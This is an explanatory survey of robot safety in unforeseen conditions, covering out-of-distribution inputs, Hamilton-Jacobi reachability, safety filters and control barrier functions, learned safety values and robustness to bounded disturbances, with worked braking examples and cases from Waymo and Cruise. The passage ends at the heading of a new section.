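# Robot safety in situations the designers did not model: reachability, robustness and statistical uncertainty

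## Learned controllers and the situations nobody modelled

Robot safety in unmodelled situations is the study of how to keep a robot from doing harm in conditions its designers did not foresee, such as when a delivery drone meets a gust stronger than any in its test flights or a driverless car reaches a flooded street. The problem became harder once engineers began to fit control software to data instead of writing every rule by hand. A fitted function gives an output for any input, even one unlike anything in the data, and the output alone does not show whether the input resembled the data.

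### From sensing to motion

Control engineers describe a robot by its state, the numbers that determine what can happen to it next. For a vehicle on flat ground, Andrea Bajcsy, in *Safety and Uncertainty*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, uses four: two for position, one for velocity and one for heading. An action is whatever the robot can choose from moment to moment. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, chooses how hard to drive each of them. A dynamics model then predicts the next state:

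x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here x is the state, u is the robot's action, and d is everything else that affects the outcome, such as friction, outside forces or another agent.

A braking car shows how much safety depends on f. In the opening lecture of her course *Embodied AI Safety*, Bajcsy gives a deliberately crude safety rule: brake if the car in front is less than one car length away, otherwise keep going. A car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is gravity. Suppose the car in front is stationary, a car length is 4.5 metres, and the brakes act at once. On dry asphalt (μ about 0.7), the rule prevents a crash at speeds up to about 28 km/h. On ice (μ about 0.1), the same code prevents a crash only up to about 11 km/h.

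A learned controller, or policy, is a function fitted to data that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In behaviour cloning, a common method, people guide the robot through a task, engineers record each observation o with the matching action a, and an optimiser adjusts the policy π until the average of ‖π(o) − a‖² is small. Bajcsy gives the example of an arm that sorts waste. In the demonstrations, M&Ms went in the organic bin and paper in the recycling. In use, the arm encountered Doritos, thumb tacks and a napkin, and the policy still produced a motion for each.

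The sorting arm is controlled end to end, with one function that turns images into motion. Other robots divide this work among modules. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery drone with separate modules for perception, predicting what others will do, planning and driving the propellers. An error in perception can then pass through the other three modules.

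A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. A household robot with such a policy can act on a request to carry a hot drink to the sofa. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy usually receives only the instruction and the images, with no separate input for what must stay unharmed. Training does not make up for this, because developers still train these policies mainly to complete tasks and much less to respect open-ended safety requirements, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026).

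The last term is the world model. When a robot arm pulls a cup out of a cluttered shelf, the clutter shifts in ways that are hard to write equations for. A world model learns them from raw sensor recordings instead. *AnySafe* (2025) describes it as learning a compressed description of the scene, called the latent state, together with how actions change that description. The robot can then try out a pull inside the model before making it. However, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safety check that runs on the latent state can distinguish only what the compression keeps. If the latent state does not record whether the cup is full, the check gives the same result for a full cup and an empty one.

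### Four kinds of unmodelled situation

An unmodelled situation is one that the dynamics model, the training data or the safety specification does not represent. Four kinds are worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one often does not help with another.

A robot's dynamics may differ from its model. The standard examples are a car on ice and a quadrotor in a gust, but the change can also be slow. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose motors wear out until a learned dynamics model becomes dangerously inaccurate. The streets below look the same, other traffic behaves normally, and the existing rule against crashing covers the danger.

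In another kind of situation, the input looks unlike the training data. For example, engineers train the drone's vision system on daytime images and the operator flies it at night. The air and the motors have not changed, and the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), does not. Worn motors change that relation, so more images of any kind would not help with them.

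Another agent may do something unforeseen. Suppose the drone gathers its data on other aircraft during slow, cautious flights, and then flies aggressively. The others now react in ways the recordings never captured, even though the drone's cameras and propellers work perfectly. In this example, also from Sinha and colleagues, the robot's own change in behaviour creates the novel situation. In the equation above, d includes both gusts and rival drones, but they are worth separating because a gust, unlike a rival drone, has no aims and does not respond to what the robot does.

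Finally, some hazards are missing from the specification. Designers tell a robot what to avoid with a failure set, the states that count as failures in themselves. For an indoor robot, this set might contain every position too close to a wall, a chair or a person. It would then omit a hazard that Bajcsy mentions, coffee spilled on the floor, because the spill isn't an obstacle. The robot may drive through the coffee even if it detects the spill clearly and predicts its own path correctly.

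The cause of a real incident is rarely so clear. ABC7 News reported that two driverless Cruise cars drove through yellow caution tape and over downed power lines in San Francisco after a storm. A witness quoted in DP Tribune's *Cruise robotaxis blocked a road in San Francisco after a storm* (2023) thought the cars had not detected the tape. If so, the fault was in the input, but a bystander could not have distinguished this from a fault in the specification, where the cars detected the tape but had no rule about it.

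In the best-documented case, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator that covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, but its account suggests that the car perceived the hazard correctly and responded wrongly, by slowing down for deep water instead of staying out of it. The water then swept the car into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). The event therefore involved at least two kinds of unmodelled situation, a wrong response to a detected hazard and a change in the car's dynamics.

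Waymo's interim remedy kept its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes a car less likely to encounter a flooded road but doesn't specify what it should do if it encounters one. In November 2026, cars stalled on flooded San Francisco streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

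Even the company may find it hard to tell these kinds of fault apart. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in what the designers specified and the second a fault in perception, and the repair addressed both.

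### When an unusual input matters

Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition beyond that. Machine-learning researchers usually ask how far a model's accuracy falls on such data. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should instead ask how the unusual input affects the behaviour of the whole robot. On this system-level view, a component's wrong output matters only if it makes the robot as a whole perform worse.

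In their contrasting example, a delivery drone's object detector fails to recognise both a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. The two detector errors are alike, but missing the tree is more dangerous because it is in the flight path, while the bird will probably never come near the drone. A monitor that measures only how strange the image is might well rank the bird higher.

The timing of errors matters too. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second and takes ten images a second, so that it covers 1.5 metres between images. If the tree first comes into view at 26 metres and the drone needs 20 metres to swerve, it can miss the tree in four images in a row and still escape by detecting it in the fifth. If it misses the tree in the fifth image as well, it will crash. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other speeds and distances. The same number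 of errors scattered over the flight might do no harm, but errors caused by nightfall persist for the whole flight, which is why Sinha and colleagues treat correlation over time as a research problem of its own.

A model can also fail badly on an input that is in-distribution but rare, because a finite data set contains few examples of it. A novelty detector would not be expected to flag such an input.

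*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) offers an earlier way to detect which novelties matter. Its method monitors how well the robot performs its task in new surroundings, rather than the surroundings themselves. New colours or lighting don't affect performance, so they don't trigger the detector, but a denser field of obstacles worsens performance and triggers it within a handful of trials. The robot therefore has to perform badly a few times first, which is tolerable for a drone in a netted test hall but hardly for a car among pedestrians. A monitor that acts before the first failure has to predict consequences, using models that may themselves be unreliable in the new situation.

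False alarms also cause problems. SFist points to a video of earlier Waymo cars stopping in the middle of traffic for small puddles, and guesses that later cars drove into floods because Waymo over-corrected. Nothing in Waymo's filing supports this guess. Still, a designer who adjusts a single threshold to reduce unnecessary stops will get more cars driving into floods, and vice versa.

### Safety beyond collision avoidance

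Researchers now often discuss these problems as open-world robot safety. Bajcsy gave a seminar talk at Princeton titled *Towards Open World Robot Safety* (2024) on 6 December 2024, and robotics papers had written of "open-world autonomy" before that. Her graduate course at Carnegie Mellon, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2025), took up the same theme that spring, using "open world" to mean unstructured, real environments. *What Does Safety Mean for Generalist Robots?* (Bajcsy, 2026), for a seminar series in autumn 2026, adapts the argument to robots that can attempt any task and adds overheated items that burn or melt to the list of things a robot should guard against.

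She complains throughout that roboticists equate safety with avoiding collisions. They had good reasons for doing so. Distance is easy to measure, and a failure set such as "all states in which robot and person are less than half a metre apart" takes one line to write. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) credits this clean formalism with decades of progress and with strong assurances for cars, drones and walking robots.

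But plenty of harm involves no collision by the robot. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches only the lamp and passes every clearance check, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. They also cite an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller modelled the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. A specification that covers only obstacles cannot express why the slower stop was better.

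Collision avoidance can also be too strict a requirement. Bajcsy reminds her students that a car that swerves around an empty plastic bag has avoided a collision that would have hurt no one.

In other cases, the danger depends on what the objects are, and it can't be identified from shape and distance alone. Sinha and colleagues call these cases semantic safety, with examples such as a blanket left on a space heater and an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old. Sinha and colleagues do not draw a sharp line between semantic and physical safety, since the blanket eventually burns. The two differ in how much context the judgement needs and how long the harm takes to occur.

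Tsai and colleagues use "open-world safety" in a slightly different sense from Bajcsy, who widens the list of failures. They mean that a household robot should keep meeting specified safety requirements in unseen situations, even when it cannot finish the task. For example, it should not spill a drink on anyone, even with a new load, a new request or a slippery floor. A robot can meet this definition and still fail Bajcsy's, or the reverse.

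### Three questions for a safety method

The first step is to establish whether the robot can still avoid failure. A car heading towards a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. Control theorists call the states from which failure is unavoidable the unsafe set, and a robot has to act before it enters that set.

Any calculation of the unsafe set relies on the model f, and the car on ice shows that a sensible rule can fail when f is wrong. Engineers can prepare for the worst case within a bound on the gusts or the friction error, but they must first choose that bound.

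Another question is whether the robot can detect that an input is unfamiliar. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, should rise when the sorting arm sees its first napkin. For policies built on models trained on internet-scale data, Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for an input to lie outside the distribution.

Bajcsy's course, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety*, draws on control theory for ways to compute safe decisions and on machine learning for ways to quantify uncertainty and detect anomalies. The two research communities have mostly worked on different parts of the problem. Both kinds of method are needed, since an alarm is useless if no safe action remains. Neither will identify coffee on the floor as a hazard unaided. A calculation of the unsafe set takes the failure set as given, and a robot that has encountered a thousand spills may register no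 uncertainty about driving through the next one.

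## States from which failure can no longer be avoided

Failure often becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² at most, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 9 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

Contact with the wall is in the failure set. A robot 9 metres away at 10 m/s hasn't failed yet, but its state is in the unsafe set because it will hit the wall whatever it does. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a drone that hasn't collided with anything but is unsafe because it is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The same holds for failures other than collisions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura,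 Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that yanks up the bottom of an open bag of Skittles. After a hard enough pull, the sweets will spill even if the arm slows down or turns the bag, and this is true before any spill is visible.

A monitor that checks only the failure set will therefore raise the alarm when no action can help. The rule from Bajcsy's course is to brake when the obstacle is less than a car length (4.5 metres) away. Following this rule at 10 m/s, the robot above would brake too late and hit the wall at about 7 m/s. A fixed buffer of 10 metres would let it stop in time, but would also halt a robot moving at 1 m/s, which needs only 10 centimetres to stop. No single distance works for both, because the unsafe set depends on speed as well as position.

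An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state where disaster is certain. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The idea predates today's learned controllers. Fraichard and Asama wrote about "inevitable collision states" in a 2003 paper that *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) cites.

### The safety value

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the unsafe set from the failure set, the actions available to the robot and the dynamics model. With no disturbance, the model is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u is the action.

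The designer first describes the failure set with a margin function l(x), which is negative inside the set and positive outside it. l is usually the distance to the nearest failure. For the robot and the wall, l is the remaining distance D.

The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have from state x onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

V(x) = max over policies of ( min over all t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) )

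In the Intent Robotics Lab's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy describes V as the closest the system gets to failure under the best strategy. If V(x) is negative, the system enters the failure set even under the best strategy, so the unsafe set is {x : V(x) < 0}.

Nobody can try out every policy over an endless future. Instead, solvers use a recursion, which Nakamura and colleagues write as

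V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

The robot's closest approach to failure happens either now or later. If it happens now, it equals l(x). If it happens later, it equals V(f(x,u)), the value of the next state, where the robot chooses the action u that makes this value largest. V(x) is the smaller of the two. The safest policy always takes that action, so computing V provides both an alarm and an escape manoeuvre for every state in the model.

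For the braking robot there is a formula. At speed v with maximum braking a, it stops after v²/(2a), so

V = D − v²/(2a)

A robot 12 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², needs 10 metres to stop, so the value is 12 − 10 = 2 metres. At 9 metres from the wall, the value is −1 metre. The recursion gives the same result in steps of one second. The table shows the robot braking fully from two starting points; in the model it can pass through the wall.

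| Time | Start at 12 m | Start at 9 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m away at 10 m/s | 9 m away at 10 m/s |
| 1 s | 4.5 m away at 5 m/s | 1.5 m away at 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 2 m away, at rest | 1 m past the wall, at rest |
| Smallest margin | 2 m | −1 m |

The calculation works backwards from the last row, where the robot is at rest 2 metres from the wall and the value is 2. One second earlier the value is min{4.5, 2} = 2, and at the start it is min{12, 2} = 2. Each step takes the maximum over actions. If the robot coasted for the first second instead of braking, it would be 2 metres from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. It would need another 10 metres to stop, so the value would be 2 − 10 = −8 metres. Braking gives the higher value, so the safest policy brakes.

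A computer can find the final values by starting with V = l everywhere and applying the recursion repeatedly until the values no longer change. Each pass extends the calculation one second further into the future. For the robot at 9 metres, the initial guess is 9. After one pass it is 1.5, which would still count as safe, and after two passes it is −1.

For a vehicle that steers, whether failure can be avoided also depends on its heading. Nakamura and colleagues use a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s, can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it drives straight at the centre of the obstacle, it must begin to turn by the time it is a little over half a metre from the edge. If it faces the other way, it is safe at any distance. The region of unsafe positions therefore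 keeps its shape but rotates around the obstacle as the car's heading changes.

Many papers call the unsafe set a "backward reachable tube". *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, reverses the sign convention, so its positive values mean danger.

### Why a minimum and not a sum

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, normally maximises the sum of rewards over time. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) argue in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that such a sum is unsuitable for reasoning about safety.

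Suppose, for example, the reward is the margin in metres, measured once a second for five seconds. One route has margins of 4, 4, −1, 4 and 4, where −1 is a collision, and another has a margin of 1 throughout. The sums are 15 and 5, so a learner that maximises the sum would choose the route with the collision. A learner that maximises the minimum would choose the other route, because its minimum is 1 rather than −1.

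Even with a large fixed penalty subtracted for each collision, a long enough run of large margins would outweigh the penalty. A reward of −1 for failure and 0 for everything else makes the sum negative exactly when the robot fails. But a robot with 2 metres to spare and one with 2 centimetres to spare both score 0, so the score does not change as the robot nears the boundary.

### The safety filter

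The safety value allows engineers to add protection without changing the task policy. A safety filter is a runtime layer that overrides the task policy only when its action would lead into the unsafe set. The task policy can be anything, including a neural network or a person with a joystick.

In each control cycle, the robot estimates its state x, the task policy proposes an action, and the filter evaluates V(x). If V(x) is above zero, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the action of the safest policy. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) calls this a last-resort filter because it doesn't change the robot's action until the robot reaches the boundary of the unsafe set.

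The rule needs only the present value of V because, whenever V(x) is at least zero, the recursion guarantees an action that leads to another state where V is at least zero, and the same is true there. The set of states where V is at least zero is therefore controlled-invariant, meaning that some policy can keep the robot inside it forever.

In practice, the switch has to come slightly before V reaches zero. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the robot coasts at 10 m/s, so that V falls by 1 metre per cycle. A robot with a value of 0.4 metres passes the test, but by the next cycle its value is −0.6. The designer therefore sets the threshold to at least the most V can fall in one cycle. If the task policy can also accelerate at 3 m/s², V can fall by about 1.6 metres per cycle, because the wall gets closer and the stopping distance grows.

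The filter's threshold is 1 metre, and a robot that only coasts starts 20 metres from the wall with a value of 10. The filter does nothing for nine cycles, while the value falls to 1, and then brakes fully. During full braking the value stays at 1, because each metre the robot travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre. The robot comes to rest 1 metre from the wall.

A designer can instead test the value of the next state, V(f(x,u)), for each proposed action. Hsu and colleagues show that there is a perfect filter that overrides an action only if it would immediately take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. This test requires the dynamics model, or a learned substitute, while the robot is running.

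### Correcting an action gradually

A last-resort filter goes from no braking to full braking within one cycle, which is uncomfortable for a passenger and can unsettle a load. Control barrier functions avoid this by limiting how fast the robot may approach the boundary. A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive on a set of states that excludes all failures, and at every state in this set there is some action for which

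h(f(x,u)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. In other words, h may lose at most a fraction α of its present value in each step. Among all actions that satisfy this, the filter picks the one closest to what the task policy proposed. Liu (2025), in *Reachable Sets for Control and Planning*, gives the version for continuous time, where the filter solves a small quadratic programme in each control cycle to find the least change to the action.

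The safety value can itself serve as h. By the recursion, V(x) is never larger than the value after the safest action, so an action that does not lower V always exists. For the braking robot with α = 0.1 and ten cycles a second, the two filters respond as follows at 10 m/s:

| Distance to wall | Safety value | Last-resort filter (threshold 1 m) | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | none | none |
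| 15 m | 5 m | none | brakes at about 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | none | brakes at about 4 m/s² |
| 11 m | 1 m | brakes at 5 m/s² | brakes at about 4.5 m/s² |

At 15 metres, for example, the value may fall by at most 0.5 metres in the cycle. Coasting would lower the value by 1 metre, and braking at half strength reduces the drop to 0.5 metres. The control barrier function intervenes earlier and more often, but each correction is smaller.

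Oh and colleagues found the same pattern with people. They put 83 volunteers in a racing simulator on the Silverstone circuit and gave 29 a last-resort filter, 29 a control barrier filter and 25 no help. Both filters used the same learned safety value and differed only in how they intervened. The control barrier filter was active for more of the driving time (30.3%, against 19.7% for the last-resort filter), but it changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs less, by an average of 0.184 against 0.305 on a scale where each input runs from −1 to 1. Drivers also felt significantly more in control with the control barrier filter, which intervenes gradually.

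Its effect on safety is less clear. Drivers with the control barrier filter left the track significantly less often than those with no filter. They also had fewer failures than the last-resort group, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the reduction in collisions with the opponent's car. Oh and colleagues partly attribute the collision result to training, which treated the other cars as part of the environment and not as adversaries. The simulator ran with ideal weather, no wind and no tyre wear. The study is good evidence about how people experience the two kinds of intervention, but it didn't test the filters in unmodelled situations.

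Engineers often write a control barrier function by hand because the full V is hard to compute. The resulting safe set is usually smaller than the one V would give. Liu argues for using the largest invariant set one can find, since this leaves the robot the most room to do its job.

### Safe robots that do not finish the task

The 1-metre threshold keeps the robot from hitting the wall if it reacts late, but it would also prevent the robot from docking with a charger on that wall if that were its task.

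Hsu and colleagues point out that finding some safe set is easy. In a room where nothing else moves, a robot that stands still avoids all collisions but does nothing useful. They also recall early social robots that froze among pedestrians, and prototype driverless cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. In a similar case from Bajcsy's lecture, a car aborts its merge although the human driver would have yielded.

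Some of these failures come from an unsafe set that is drawn too large. Hsu and colleagues prove that, with the exact set, the best task policy behind a perfect filter does as well as the best policy designed to be safe from the start. But this result assumes that the task policy was optimised with the filter in place. A policy trained without the filter can get stuck. For example, if a policy drives a robot straight towards a goal on the far side of a table, the filter turns the robot away each time it nears the table and the policy then turns it back, so the robot avoids the table but never reaches the goal. V contains no information about the goal, so the filter doesn't choose between escaping left and escaping right according to which one leads around the table.

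A robot that does nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counts only collisions, so results for a filter also need to include how often the robot finishes its task.

### Why grids run out

The traditional way to compute V is to divide the state space into a grid, store a value for each cell and apply the recursion until the values converge. Each added dimension of the state multiplies the number of cells by the number of grid points along that dimension. The figures in the table are calculated for 100 points per dimension, 4 bytes per cell and a computer that updates a billion cells a second.

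| Dimensions | Example | Cells | Memory | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a car at fixed speed | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | two such cars | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | a quadrotor | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

A quadrotor's state has twelve dimensions because position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation each need three numbers. A coarser grid with only 10 points per dimension would need 10¹² cells, but in a room 10 metres long its points would be about a metre apart, which is too far for flight near a wall.

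Published limits vary a little. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the limit for direct use at five dimensions and mention attempts at seven on very coarse grids, where numerical errors quickly build up. Oh and colleagues put the limit at six, and Liu at about seven. For other methods, Liu gives limits of about four dimensions for hand-made control barrier functions and about eight for a technique based on polynomials. All of these limits are below the number of dimensions needed for the quadrotor, and far below the number needed for a robot arm among loose objects. Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks, which store V as a function with a fixed number of parameters instead of a table.

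### Training a network on the equation itself

A neural network usually needs examples with correct answers. For V in high dimensions there are none, since computing them is the problem. Bansal and Tomlin get around this by using the equation as the teacher. Their method, DeepReach, works in continuous time, where the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V = l at the final time

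H, the maximum over u of ∇V · f(x,u), is the fastest rate at which the robot can raise V by moving. The equation requires both terms to be at least zero and one of them to equal zero. If l − V is zero, the robot is at its closest approach to failure now. If the other term is zero, the closest approach is still to come, and V stays constant while the robot follows the safest policy, as it did for the braking robot.

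During training, the computer picks random states and times and measures how far the network's output violates the equation. An optimiser then adjusts the network to reduce the violation. A constant function would also satisfy the differential part, so a second term in the loss penalises any difference between V and l at the final time. Training starts at the final time and gradually extends backwards, so that the known values spread to earlier times.

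The equation contains the slopes of V, so the network must approximate these accurately as well as V itself. Common networks are built from straight-line pieces, so their slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions instead. In their comparison, networks with other functions had errors about ten times as large.

They tested the method on a chase between two vehicles, a game with a known solution. In three dimensions, training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and the network's unsafe set differed from the one computed on a 101 × 101 × 101 grid by 0.43% of the volume. When they described the same chase in six dimensions, training took 17 hours and the error was about the same. This suggests that training time depends on how complicated V is and not on the number of dimensions, but the test was favourable because the underlying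 function was the same in both cases.

Engineers had usually handled problems with several vehicles one pair at a time and combined the unsafe sets. In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, DeepReach found further unsafe states in which a pursuer can force the other two to collide with each other, although each pair on its own would be safe. Training took 20 hours. It took 25 hours for a ten-dimensional problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road. Neither problem had a grid solution to compare with, so the evidence is a set of simulated runs that behaved as the network predicted. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the growth in computation for every system. They suspect that V has a simpler underlying structure for many common robots.

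### Learning the value by trial and error

DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics, while reinforcement learning needs only a simulator or recorded experience. However, according to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the recursion for V is not a contraction, so repeated updates do not necessarily shrink the error in a bad initial guess.

For example, a robot parked 2 metres from the wall with its brakes locked has a true value of 2. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the recursion reads V = min{2, V}. The correct value satisfies this equation, but so does −5, since min{2, −5} = −5. If a network's initial value is −5, no number of updates will correct it. The grid method avoids this problem because it starts from V = l, whereas a network starts from arbitrary values.

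Fisac and colleagues solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the form that Nakamura and colleagues use, the recursion becomes

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

For the parked robot with γ = 0.9, a guess of V = −5 becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.3. This reduces the error from 7 to 6.3, and each further update reduces it by another 10%, so V converges to 2. *λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step.

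The program then learns from experience. It records a state, an action, the margin and the next state, uses these to calculate the right-hand side of the equation, and moves the network's output a little towards the result. Many programs learn a function Q(x,u), the value if the robot takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. This makes a filter easier to run because Q already includes the effect of the action, so the robot needs no separate dynamics model. Oh and colleagues built both of their racing filters this way. Each observation consisted of 133 numbers, and training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million simulation steps.

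Fisac and colleagues checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions on small problems, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Researchers still use the approach. *CrossSafe* (2026) starts from the same undiscounted recursion and trains its filter by reinforcement learning, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the discounted version to cars. Nakamura and colleagues apply it inside a world model, where the state is a compressed camera image.

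However, discounting can give an unsafe state a positive value. Take the robot 9 metres from the wall again, with steps of one second and γ = 0.9. The final state, 1 metre past the wall, has a value of −1. One second earlier, when the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, the discounted value is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.75. At the start it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−0.75) = 0.225. This is positive, so a filter with a threshold of zero would classify the robot as safe even though it can no longer avoid the wall. The value should depend only on the smallest margin, but discounting adds part of the large margin at the start.

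With γ = 0.99 the result is −0.88, close to the true value of −1, and as γ approaches 1 the discounted solution converges to the original. But learning slows as γ increases. Halving an error takes seven updates with γ = 0.9 and 69 with γ = 0.99. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted methods for changing what the value means, and proposes a different recursion that is a contraction and keeps the boundary at zero. In its experiments, the boundaries closely matched conventional Hamilton-Jacobi solutions. This recursion removes the error that discounting introduces, but the network's own errors remain.

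### What a learned value no longer proves

If V is exact, a positive value proves that a safe policy exists in the model, and a negative value proves that none does. A learned V is an estimate. It might be too low, which can make the robot stop unnecessarily, or too high, which can let it drive into a state from which it cannot recover.

Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that a learned network will inevitably make errors, which makes theoretical guarantees hard to give. The errors in their comparison, where the figure was 0.43%, lay along the boundary of the unsafe set, which is where a last-resort filter makes its decisions. A robot that often operates close to that boundary could therefore meet the errors far more often than 0.43% of the time. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) note that the unsafe set is only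 as accurate as the learned value, and they use random simulations to bound the share of wrongly approved states.

Reinforcement learning adds its own problems. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while it trains on new experience, and the many samples needed for a good estimate. Collecting these samples is especially difficult when the robot learns in the real world, because it has to fail each time to produce a sample of a failure.

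Simulation can recover part of the proof. If engineers simulate the learned safest policy from some state and the robot comes to a safe stop, then that state is safe in the model, whatever value the network assigns it. A simulated crash doesn't prove the state unsafe, because a better policy might have prevented it. Oh and colleagues describe similar methods, which treat the learned controller as an untrusted fallback and check it while the robot runs. They did not verify their own racing filter this way, and rely on its low failure rate in the simulator.

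Even an exact V establishes safety only under the model f, which may not match the real road. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the braking robot has 2 metres to spare if it can brake at 5 m/s². On ice it may manage only 1 m/s² and need 50 metres to stop. Its true safety value is then −38 metres, but a filter computed for dry ground still gives 2 and lets the robot drive on.

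## Preparing for the worst disturbance within a bound

The braking robot's filter fails on ice because its model contains a single braking strength, 5 m/s². An engineer who knows that the floor is sometimes dusty can use a range instead, say 3 to 5 m/s², and require the robot to stay safe at every strength in that range. A robot is robust if it can keep out of the failure set under every disturbance in a stated set, called the disturbance bound. The bound can cover gusts, friction, the weight of an unknown load or any other difference between the model and the real machine.

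A robot moving at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 metres to stop. At 12 metres from the wall, its safety value falls from 2 metres to 12 − 16.7 = −4.7 metres, so this state is now in the unsafe set.

Ice, where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², is still outside the range. A filter designed for 3 m/s², with a threshold of 1 metre, starts to brake 17.7 metres from the wall. On ice the robot would still hit the wall at about 8 m/s, because the filter's calculation, though correct, relies on a false bound.

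### A game against the disturbance

To compute a robust safety value, engineers treat the disturbance as an opponent. The recursion becomes

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of ( min over d of V(f(x,u,d)) ) }

The robot still chooses u to maximize the next value, but now the opponent chooses the disturbance d, within the bound, to minimize it. For the braking robot, the opponent always chooses 3 m/s². In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, named partly after Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who studied games of pursuit.

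The analysis treats the disturbance as an opponent trying to make the robot fail, although real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no intent. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that this is useful because a robot that can withstand the worst disturbance within the bound can also withstand all the milder ones.

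The outcome of the game can depend on which player moves first. Suppose a drone is one time step away from hitting the centre of a pole with a radius of half a metre. In that step, the drone can move 1 metre left or right, and a gust can also push it 1 metre left or right. If the gust moves second, it cancels the drone's move and the drone hits the pole. If the drone moves second, it moves in the same direction as the gust and passes 2 metres from the pole's centre.

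In the recursion above, the disturbance moves second, which is the more cautious choice. Fisac and colleagues make a similar assumption in continuous time. Their disturbance can depend on what the robot has done up to the present, but not on what it will do next. They also show that the order makes no difference in their model, because the control and the disturbance have separate effects on the motion that add together. The order can still matter in discrete time, because each choice is fixed for a whole step.

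### The price of a larger bound

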